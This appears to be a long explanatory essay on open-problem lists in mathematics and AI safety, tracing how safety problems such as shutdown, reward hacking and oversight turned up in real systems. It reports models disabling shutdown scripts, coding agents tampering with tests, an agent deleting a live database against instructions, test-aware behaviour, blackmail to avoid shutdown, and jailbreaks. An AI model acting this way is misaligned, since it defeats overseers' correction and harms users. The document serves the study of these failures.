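In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) says that colleagues have told him they will stop posting preprints. He has seen trainees rush papers online for fear that someone else will carry out a strategy they had outlined, and he now tells his own students to be careful about sharing unfinished work. These are one mathematician's anecdotes from a few alarming weeks, and nobody seems to have measured how common such secrecy is.

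Others have responded by publishing more lists. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM* (a new project, not the American Institute of Mathematics), announced a public collection of open problems in applied mathematics, with precise statements, motivation and references. He hopes students and early-career researchers will explore the problems together and share proposed proofs.

The claim that people are using up good problems faster than they find them is harder to check. People and AI systems solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark in less than three months, so the editors of a list like that would need about six new problems a month to keep it the same length. A single workshop can produce dozens of questions in an afternoon, but it may not be easy to find six that are as fruitful as the old ones, and mathematicians often learn how fruitful a question was only years later. Tao himself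 says that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after enormous computing effort, so any shortage is likely to be worse in some areas than in others.

Secrecy would hurt new lists more than old ones. Editors of new lists depend on researchers offering their recent questions, which researchers could instead keep to themselves. Problems on an old list, such as the Millennium problems, are already widely known, so nobody can keep them secret.

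### The list or the rewards

Imagining that nobody gets credit for solving an entry helps separate the harm a list does from the harm its rewards do. The scientists in Zollman's model care only about finding the better method, yet they still sometimes agree on the worse one. Changing the rewards wouldn't help them, but editors could help by changing what they publish. For the people who took the safe 6, both the data and the rewards mattered. The data made that choice tempting, but a payment based on the group's total earnings would have made exploring worthwhile.

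Rewards explain much more of what has happened in mathematics. The Clay institute published its seven problems in 2000, and for 25 years hardly anyone said the list was damaging the subject. The list stayed the same, but solving its problems became much easier and began to serve as advertising. Kontorovich observed that AI companies value theorems for now because theorems are such effective marketing. Companies spend money to get high benchmark scores for similar reasons. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one reasoning test.

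Mathematicians had built a similar system for themselves. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other reply in Proofs and Prompts, found it strange that they would reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes unwritten rules under which the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems, definitions earn no credit, and writing explanations counts against you. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, likewise thinks the field's economics were built on the mistaken idea that theorems are its real product, long before anyone trained a model to prove them.

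A problem list contributes to the narrowing of a field by making it easy to reward people for solving the problems on it. Employers and advertisers can count solved problems, especially well-posed and famous ones, much more easily than they can count better ways of thinking about a subject.

Several people want to reward something other than solved problems. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that has gone to proofs of open problems. Tao (2026) suggests that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a new solution. Either change would tie credit more closely to the real goal, but the field would lose an agreed criterion for success. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, but they might argue for years about whether an explanation is compelling.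 Established figures would have more influence over that judgement, whereas outsiders could win on ImageNet scores without anyone's approval.

Biologists have shown that a field can deliberately change its rules on sharing. In 1996, the leading laboratories in the Human Genome Project agreed on the Bermuda Principles, under which they released new DNA sequences within about a day. The people who produced the data then risked seeing others publish the discoveries. A 2003 agreement at Fort Lauderdale asked users to credit the data's producers properly and made funders partly responsible for the arrangement. Auffinger offers it as a precedent for mathematicians, though he admits he doesn't know what their version should be. Unlike a DNA sequence, which leaves a clear record of who produced it, a promising question may pass through several conversations before anyone writes it down.

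## What became of the problems AI safety listed

Unlike the group theory problems in the first Kourovka Notebook of 1965, problems on an AI safety list can change meaning, because the systems that researchers study change every few years. Researchers published three well-known AI safety lists in 2014, 2016 and 2021, before companies sold capable language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan, write code and operate a computer. Some of the listed problems now occur regularly in these agents, while others have faded or taken a very different form.

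### Problems meant to outlast any system

The 2014 list came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that studies the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) chose problems that researchers could start on at once and that few others were studying. The answers also had to help make advanced AI safe, rather than merely capable, and the work had to be something people couldn't safely leave to AI systems. They wanted results that would be useful whether advanced AI arrived in ten years or a hundred, so they avoided questions about any particular design. Six supporting papers gave the details, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

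In one problem, an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent using ordinary causal reasoning would betray, because neither player can influence the other. But exact copies make the same choice, so if the agent cooperates, its copy will too. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general theory of what would follow if a program did something other than what it actually does. They also asked how to treat an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent only 98% of the time.

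The shutdown problem is to design an agent that switches itself off when someone presses a button, but has no reason to prevent the press or to bring it about. Penalising the agent for manipulating people doesn't solve this, because a clever agent could look for forms of manipulation that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

MIRI's researchers made progress on some entries, including how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or disprove. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a procedure whose probabilities improve the longer it runs, although it is far too slow for practical use. MIRI's researchers had no comparable answer to the shutdown problem.

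In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave (MIRI, 2024). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI had already shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017 and then to policy and public communication in 2023. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Soares as writing that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He was not referring to the 2014 list.

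Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision and then his search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee defended the team's work as a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That was a personal opinion, and MIRI's leaders hadn't claimed that the problems were unimportant. The problems had stayed the same, as Soares and Fallenstein intended, but MIRI's leaders now expected to need the answers sooner than research could supply them.

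The shutdown problem has since appeared in real systems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a test in which a model solving maths problems on a computer learns that the computer will shut it down before it finishes. The model can disable the shutdown script, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

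The researchers read Gemini's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and concluded that it was confused. It couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and sometimes it put the problems first. When they told it that allowing shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted. Soares and Fallenstein had described the failure well, but they expected agents to resist in order to protect their own preferences, and Gemini seems to have resisted because its instructions conflicted.

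### The cleaning robot's five mistakes

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers don't intend, and set aside superintelligence. They wanted problems that machine-learning researchers could test immediately. Much of their list concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

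| Problem | What the robot might do | A suggested early experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Move a block past many vases, in a new layout each time |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own perception |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object | Learn simple control tasks with the reward shown in only 10% of attempts |
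| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Toy worlds with many different avoidable disasters |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | A speech recogniser that knows when noise or an accent makes it unreliable |

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticised the list for neglecting the people and institutions around an AI system. Judged by the list's own aims, the five problems have had different outcomes.

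### Side effects and safe exploration

A robot rewarded only for moving a box loses no reward if it breaks a vase. Nobody can list everything that a robot shouldn't break, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the world. In the simplest version, the robot loses reward in proportion to how far the room's present state is from its starting state. But this penalty would also give the robot an incentive to stop people from changing the room.

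A better version compares the room with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing. This fails if doing nothing means dropping a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, because a spinning fan can be described as constantly changing or as not changing at all.

Language models have supplied much of the information about what people value that these penalties lacked. Unlike a robot in 2016, a language model can readily list things that a cleaner shouldn't break. But models don't always use this information when they act, so side effects have persisted. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live business database, although its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which restricted what the agent could reach, rather than by calculating a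 penalty for its impact.

Safe exploration has faded more as a concern. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions, and some could be disastrous. Amodei and colleagues compared this to buying a tiger to learn about tigers, when one could buy a book. Language models learn mostly from text, so they learn about the world before they act in it. Developers also do much of the later trial-and-error training on isolated computers, which resembles the list's suggestion to explore in simulation.

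The original problem still matters for robots that learn in the physical world. For language-model agents, the danger has moved from training to use, when an agent may try a command on a system it doesn't fully understand. This danger is hard to distinguish from the problem of side effects.

### Reward hacking and scalable oversight

Reward hacking, in which an agent finds an easy way to earn reward that defeats the designer's purpose, has lasted best of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues traced it to several causes. One is a poor proxy. For example, a robot rewarded for using bleach, because cleaning an office usually takes some, can earn more by pouring bleach down the drain. Another is that some physical device has to calculate the reward, and a capable agent may be able to tamper with that device.

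Coding agents do something very similar. Developers often reward them when their code passes automatic tests, and an agent can earn the reward by interfering with the test instead of fixing the code. Gleave's review of the year, *AI in 2025* (2025), describes how Bowen Baker and others caught agents doing this during training. The agents discussed the hack openly in their chains of thought. AI companies have worked hard to eliminate the behaviour, but Gleave says their engineers still often run into it.

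Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex. They also warned that an agent that finds a hack has no reason to stop. Gleave reports an Anthropic study in which a model that learned to hack rewards in real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code to make future hacking easier. This is especially worrying if AI systems are to help with safety research, the kind of work Soares and Fallenstein thought people couldn't safely delegate.

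Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when people can't check its work often enough. Someone might need hours to judge how well a robot has cleaned an office, so designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a second model to predict the careful judgement and using its predictions as the reward.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both helped write the list, tried this with other colleagues. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in which the agent did better. A model learned from these choices to predict which behaviour people preferred, and agents used its predictions to learn Atari games and simulated robot movements. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. Developers later adapted the technique to train chatbots, including ChatGPT.

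This success changed the problem by giving models a new way to hack their reward. The method was meant to train models with a limited amount of human judgement, but a chatbot rewarded for answers people like can learn to flatter them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too sycophantic.

The need for oversight has persisted and become harder to meet. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues assumed that a person with a few hours could judge an agent's work. Now an agent may write more code than anyone has time to read, or do research that its user can't evaluate. Developers can have other AI systems monitor an agent's chain of thought, and Gleave notes that such monitors can detect test hacking. But they work only if the agent's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

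### When the world differs from the training data

Distributional shift happens when a system encounters situations unlike those it was trained on. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to perform well in such situations where possible, and to detect when they were performing badly. Some of the researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clear recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident.

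"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed a method that gives each training example x the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), where p*(x) is the probability of x in real use and p₀(x) is its probability in training. Examples that resemble real use therefore count for more. Suppose 1% of 1,000 training recordings are noisy, but half of the recordings in use will be. Each noisy recording then gets a weight of 50, and each clear one about 0.5. Ten recordings determine half of the estimate of how well the system will work, so a few odd ones can badly distort it. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which nobody can check without correct answers from the new setting.

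Language models train on such varied text that ordinary changes of accent or subject cause them less trouble. But people can deliberately search for inputs that training didn't prepare the models for. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get around a model's safeguards. Within a week or two it found universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and they succeeded 100% of the time on both models.

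Training can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the training examples. In work that Gleave describes, Owain Evans and others found that some training processes accidentally produce models that misbehave across many unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Distributional shift therefore remains a broad concern, but noisy speech is no longer a good example of its hardest part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, a list of safety priorities from a May 2026 meeting, opens by noting that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users (Singapore AI Safety Institute), so these failures also matter outside laboratories.

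### What five more years changed

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) called its list a roadmap, although the list had no dates. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list. The 2021 paper renamed reward hacking "proxy gaming" and side effects "unintended consequences", and it did not give safe exploration its own heading.

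The new entries reflected what large models had begun to do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do arithmetic although nobody had specifically trained it to. Users of another model discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request produced much better pictures. Developers evidently didn't know everything their models could do, so Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that large research groups scan models for hazardous abilities.

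Companies now run tests of this kind. Gleave reports an Anthropic trial in which non-experts using Claude Opus 4.5 got almost twice as far through a procedure relevant to biological weapons as those using only the internet. Earlier models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown no statistically significant effect. The problem remains open, but researchers can measure it, which they couldn't have done with the systems of 2016.

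Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that models trained for hacking could sharply reduce the skill an attacker needs. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a group, which it believed was Chinese state-sponsored, that had used Anthropic's Claude Code agent to attack 30 targets. The agent worked largely autonomously, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Amodei and colleagues had left deliberate misuse out of their five problems because they were writing about accidents.

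### Models that recognise a test

Neither list had an entry for models that realise they are being tested, though both hinted at the problem. Amodei and colleagues suggested setting "trip wires", tempting weaknesses that an agent would exploit only if its goals had gone wrong. They added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap. Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when their experimenter was measuring them.

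In 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, presented a toy environment that gave an agent an incentive to behave differently when nobody was watching. The agent could take a forbidden shortcut across a small grid, and it lost points only if a supervisor was present. A symbol on the grid showed whether the supervisor was there, so the agent didn't have to work out for itself that it was in a test.

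When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to about 8%.

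The 8% needs careful interpretation. The pattern might also contain ideas connected with misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of what the team saw. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but think it is important to check. They also say that people had discussed this kind of behaviour for years, but nobody had observed it before 2025, apart from minor remarks by models.

The case also complicates the older problem of distributional shift. In their 2016 list, Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to help solve this problem by noticing when a situation differed from their training and acting cautiously. Sonnet 4.5 noticed the difference between a test and ordinary use and acted more cautiously in the test, which made the model harder to evaluate.

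Deception also moved from speculation to experiment. In a later post for the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author acknowledged the criticism that research on honesty used contrived situations and goaded models into lying. Gleave describes a subsequent experiment in which Apollo Research told models to achieve a goal "no matter what", and some models overwrote their intended replacement and pretended to be it. In a later study by Angus Lynch and others, models received no such instruction, but many resorted to blackmail when simulated emails suggested that someone might shut them down. The situations were still artificial, but the researchers had to do less to provoke the behaviour.

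An earlier list could have included these problems in general terms, but it is less clear that researchers could have done much with them. Nanda and colleagues advise waiting to work on a problem when today's models are very poor stand-ins for the models that matter. Their example is detecting deception in future models that might reason in numbers instead of words. They consider this problem extremely important, but don't know enough about such models to study it productively.

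### Eleven months in interpretability

Interpretability researchers changed direction faster than anyone else. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out a long list of the field's unsolved problems. Its 29 authors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, and a journal published the list that September.

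Much of it concerned reverse engineering. Researchers would divide a network into simpler parts, work out what each part does and test their explanation. Sharkey and colleagues argued that this is necessary because networks may solve problems in ways people wouldn't think of. For example, one small network learned to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, using a Fourier transform, a technique based on combining waves, and researchers understood this only after taking the network apart.

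In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. Nanda and his teammate Arthur Conmy had co-written the January list. According to its preface, the list doesn't necessarily reflect each author's views, so they need not have changed their minds within the year, though the announcement describes a shift over the previous year.

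One of their reasons was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which they had worked on for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to an idea people could understand. The team had measured progress by how accurately the features reconstructed the original activity. They improved this score, but couldn't say what a given amount of remaining error meant for their understanding of the network.

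The researchers learned more when they tried to use the features. They had predicted that a classifier built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The features did help them discover things they weren't looking for, such as signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. Simpler methods usually worked better when the target was known in advance. Lindsey's team, for instance, got its best results on Sonnet 4.5 with a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

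Models had also begun to cheat on tests, recognise when they were being evaluated and sometimes appear to scheme, so interpretability researchers had real misbehaviour to explain. But many existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools.

The team now starts with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and picks a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. It tries simple methods first, including reading the chain of thought. In exploratory work, it aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. Nanda and colleagues admit that researchers could improve at the chosen task without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that only catches models that write "I should lie now" would score perfectly on some tests but miss strategic deception.

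### The case for the older aim

A few days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared pragmatic methods to finding a bug by having the program print messages. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step, may discover several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

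He argued that the ambitious approach was making measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen components, which together had over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one.

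A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, since a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and some of that detail could always invalidate an explanation. Another commenter made a stronger argument for Gao's side. If developers train a model on a simple signal of misbehaviour, it may learn to hide the signal, whereas a deeper explanation might be harder to hide from and could show developers what to repair. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) says both camps are right about something important but are also missing something.

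The two sides disagree more about how much of the field should work on reverse engineering than about whether it is worth doing. Nanda and colleagues still want some people to pursue it, but think too many researchers prefer curiosity-driven work. Their evidence supports the criticism of reconstruction error as a measure of progress more strongly than it supports giving up on full understanding, since a bad measure can make progress hard to see even when the goal is reachable.

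The January list still had value in December. It already included monitoring models for dangerous reasoning, predicting their behaviour and using models with known faults to test explanations, all of which suit the newer approach. Sharkey and colleagues had not set dates or made every application wait for complete reverse engineering. If they had written a roadmap that put complete reverse engineering first, the team's change of aim would have disrupted much more of it.

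### Which descriptions lasted

Each entry on these lists included a failure to avoid, a setting in which to study it and often a method for preventing it. The descriptions of failures have generally lasted longer than the settings or methods. Coding agents find loopholes in their rewards much as the cleaning robot did, and people still can't check everything they want a system to learn. Safe exploration is a partial exception, because that problem depended on how agents learned, and language models learn differently.

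The experimental settings quickly became outdated. Researchers chose vases, Atari games and small grids because they suited the agents of the time, but such tests are poor evidence of whether an agent will delete a database. Short-lived settings can still be useful. Work on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017 helped produce a training method that companies later used for chatbots.

Learning from human preferences also shows that a proposed solution can outlast the setting it came from. People can compare two essays as easily as two video clips, so the method didn't depend on games. A penalty for disturbing a room, however, needs a precise description of the room and of how far it has changed, and an equivalent description is much harder to provide for an agent acting on the internet. The methods that lasted seem to be those that assumed little about the system, such as isolating an agent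 from things it could damage.

Some of the listed failures may still seem relevant only because their names are so broad. "Distributional shift" can cover a strong accent, a jailbreak and a model that behaves differently under test, and the term would probably still apply after almost any change in technology. Reward hacking is better evidence that the list anticipated real problems, because Amodei and colleagues predicted that agents would tamper with whatever calculates their reward, and coding agents have done almost exactly that by interfering with their tests.

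A failure described broadly enough to stay relevant is also hard to declare solved. Researchers could tell whether one of the 2016 experiments had succeeded, for example when an agent reached its goal without breaking a vase it had never seen. However, no single experiment could show that reward hacking is solved for every future system.

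## Disagreement over what counts as solving an AI safety problem

Suppose a company announces that it has solved reward hacking, because its new coding agent no longer tampers with the tests that check its work. One critic cares mainly about future systems escaping human control, and doubts that a well-behaved coding agent makes this less likely. Another doubts that the company's benchmark predicts what the agent will do for real customers. A third points out that many customers run code the agent writes without reading it, and expects accidents no matter how well it behaves.

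The critics dispute which harm a solution must prevent, what evidence would show that it does, and whether a change to the model can be a solution at all. Better wording would settle only some of these disputes. Members of the forum that discussed Erdős problem 728 could fix its wording in about a day because they wanted the same thing from an answer. When safety researchers want different things, a more exact problem statement may only make their disagreement clearer.

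### Real accidents and the 2016 problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the five problems on the 2016 list with real failures. For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, because companies test and improve them on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The operator, who was in the car to take over if necessary, was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. US accident investigators blamed both the operator and the company's "inadequate safety culture".

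Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had crashed into a truck in Florida because the system could not tell the truck's white side from the sky. The Tesla's driver, who was killed, could have overridden the system, but he had come to rely on it and did nothing. Both cars had a safeguard that let a person step in, but neither person did. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main causes were in how people used the safeguards rather than in how the safeguards worked.

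That conclusion is only partly right. A car that recognised the pedestrian or the truck would also have prevented the death. Most accidents have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented the accident. Engineers and regulators can each reasonably describe "the problem" as the part they know how to fix.

A success criterion for side effects that covers only an agent's actions, such as a robot breaking a vase, leaves out the harms that Raji and Dobbe describe. In their example, Netflix published customers' film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could improve on the company's own predictions by 10%. The contest was unusually well-posed, but a customer sued over the loss of privacy, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. The harm came from releasing the data, not from anything a recommendation system did. Raji and Dobbe also count the energy that developers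 use and the poorly paid work of labelling data among the side effects of AI.

For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and published studies. The programme closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. IBM had more success with genetics, where the data are consistent and well structured. Raji and Dobbe suggest that people could accept that machine learning suits some jobs and not others. They think deciding not to use AI can be a solution, whereas the 2016 list was about how to build the robot well.

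The paper's few cases were picked to fit the three problems, so they can't show how often organisational failures matter more than technical ones. They also predate the spread of language-model agents. But they show that engineers can install the safeguard a problem calls for and still fail to prevent the harm.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) takes the argument further. It responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, and draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how machines, staff, rules and managers cause accidents together. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the subject, warns against confusing safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. An unreliable weather forecast need not endanger an aircraft, because pilots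 can check it against new measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe argues that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it, and he calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. If he is right, changing a model can't solve most of the problems on the well-known safety lists.

His approach would make some other problems easier to pose, though. Investigators can judge whether an airline uses weather forecasts safely, because they know the aircraft, the crew and the accidents to avoid. When Replit separated its live databases from the ones its coding agent could reach, anyone could check that the separation worked. But such a solution covers only one company's product, so other companies have to find their own.

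Researchers who worry mainly about more capable systems have reason to think outside safeguards won't be enough, because an AI system, unlike a weather model, might try to mislead the people who rely on it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research says that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2016 list who now runs Anthropic, expects systems more powerful than people to have many more ways to hide their actions. Monitors and managers can't correct actions they can't detect, so someone also has to work on what the model is trying to do.

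These researchers also have less faith in learning from accidents. Raji and Dobbe want people to identify safety problems from real cases, as crash investigators do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, lacks safe feedback of this kind. If developers deploy a misaligned system because they assessed it too optimistically, it could cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the mistake.

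Neither argument refutes the other. A deceptive model would be one more hazard in Dobbe's wider system, and that system would still need rules about who may run the model and what the model can access. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat alignment as one of many defences. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and think society's resilience to harm is the most neglected defence. The two camps disagree most about whether future models will be able to defeat safeguards that work today, and past accidents can't settle that.

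### What a safety score measures

People who agree on the harm and accept that changing the model could solve it still need evidence that the change works. They often rely on benchmark scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides a model's general ability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, using the weighted total that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

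The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In these results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 81.2% |
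| MT-Bench | Conversations, graded for what people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting people's attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
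| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could therefore raise its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Safetywashing can happen even when a benchmark's designers try to prevent it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that contain enough information to answer correctly, as a comparison for its ambiguous questions. Scores on these comparison questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety measure.

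The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Many researchers measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that gives every answer with confidence c and gets a fraction a of them right, one version of the score is (a − c)² + a(1 − a), where only the first term measures calibration.

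Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time but always assigns 100% confidence. It is overconfident, but its score is much better, at 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the calibration term alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

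A benchmark can matter for safety even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that won't disappear as models improve. Their test helps decide who deserves credit for progress, but it doesn't measure whether people are safer. They acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

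"Safetywashing" goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. GPQA's designers, for example, wanted questions hard enough for experiments in which people supervise a model that knows more than they do. A model's own score on those questions doesn't measure how well anyone could supervise it, so the high correlation between GPQA scores and general capabilities reveals little about whether oversight research is worthwhile. The correlation does show that researchers lacked a good measure of success.

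### Safety benchmarks that disagree

Another weakness, found in later studies, is that safety benchmarks with the same label can rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked the models in similar orders, but benchmarks that shared a safety label (refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content) often showed no agreement, or even opposite orders. The paper doesn't treat this as proof of bad design, since a concept such as bias may have several separate parts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a check of 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks, which also found little agreement.

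This makes overall safety scores hard to interpret. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) explains that the HELM Safety test suite averages five benchmarks into one number, which people commonly read as a measure of a model's safety. If the benchmarks rank models differently, the highest-scoring model may depend on which five the designers chose.

Many benchmarks also are not clearly based on any agreed idea of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 of them and found that only 79 based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 143, the model gave one reply to one prompt, which is a poor test of an agent that works for hours. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to cover.

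An exact score can hide the fact that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as success. Two laboratories could use different benchmarks, each accurately report scores that show a reduction in harmful bias, and still disagree about whose model is less biased.

### Is alignment nearly solved?

The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. The next month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

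Transformer gives the reasons for such optimism. One is that language models already learn a good deal about human values from text. Progress has also come in many small steps, so developers can find mistakes in one model and correct them in the next. Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and still be all right.

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did better on questions about ethics but flattered users more and behaved worse in the adventure games. This is a reason to be careful with the argument about values, although the models dated from 2024 or earlier and developers have since changed how they train models.

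Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But he describes the present work as alignment "on easy mode", because models aren't yet superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger also thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and says nobody has seen how well today's methods will work for this.

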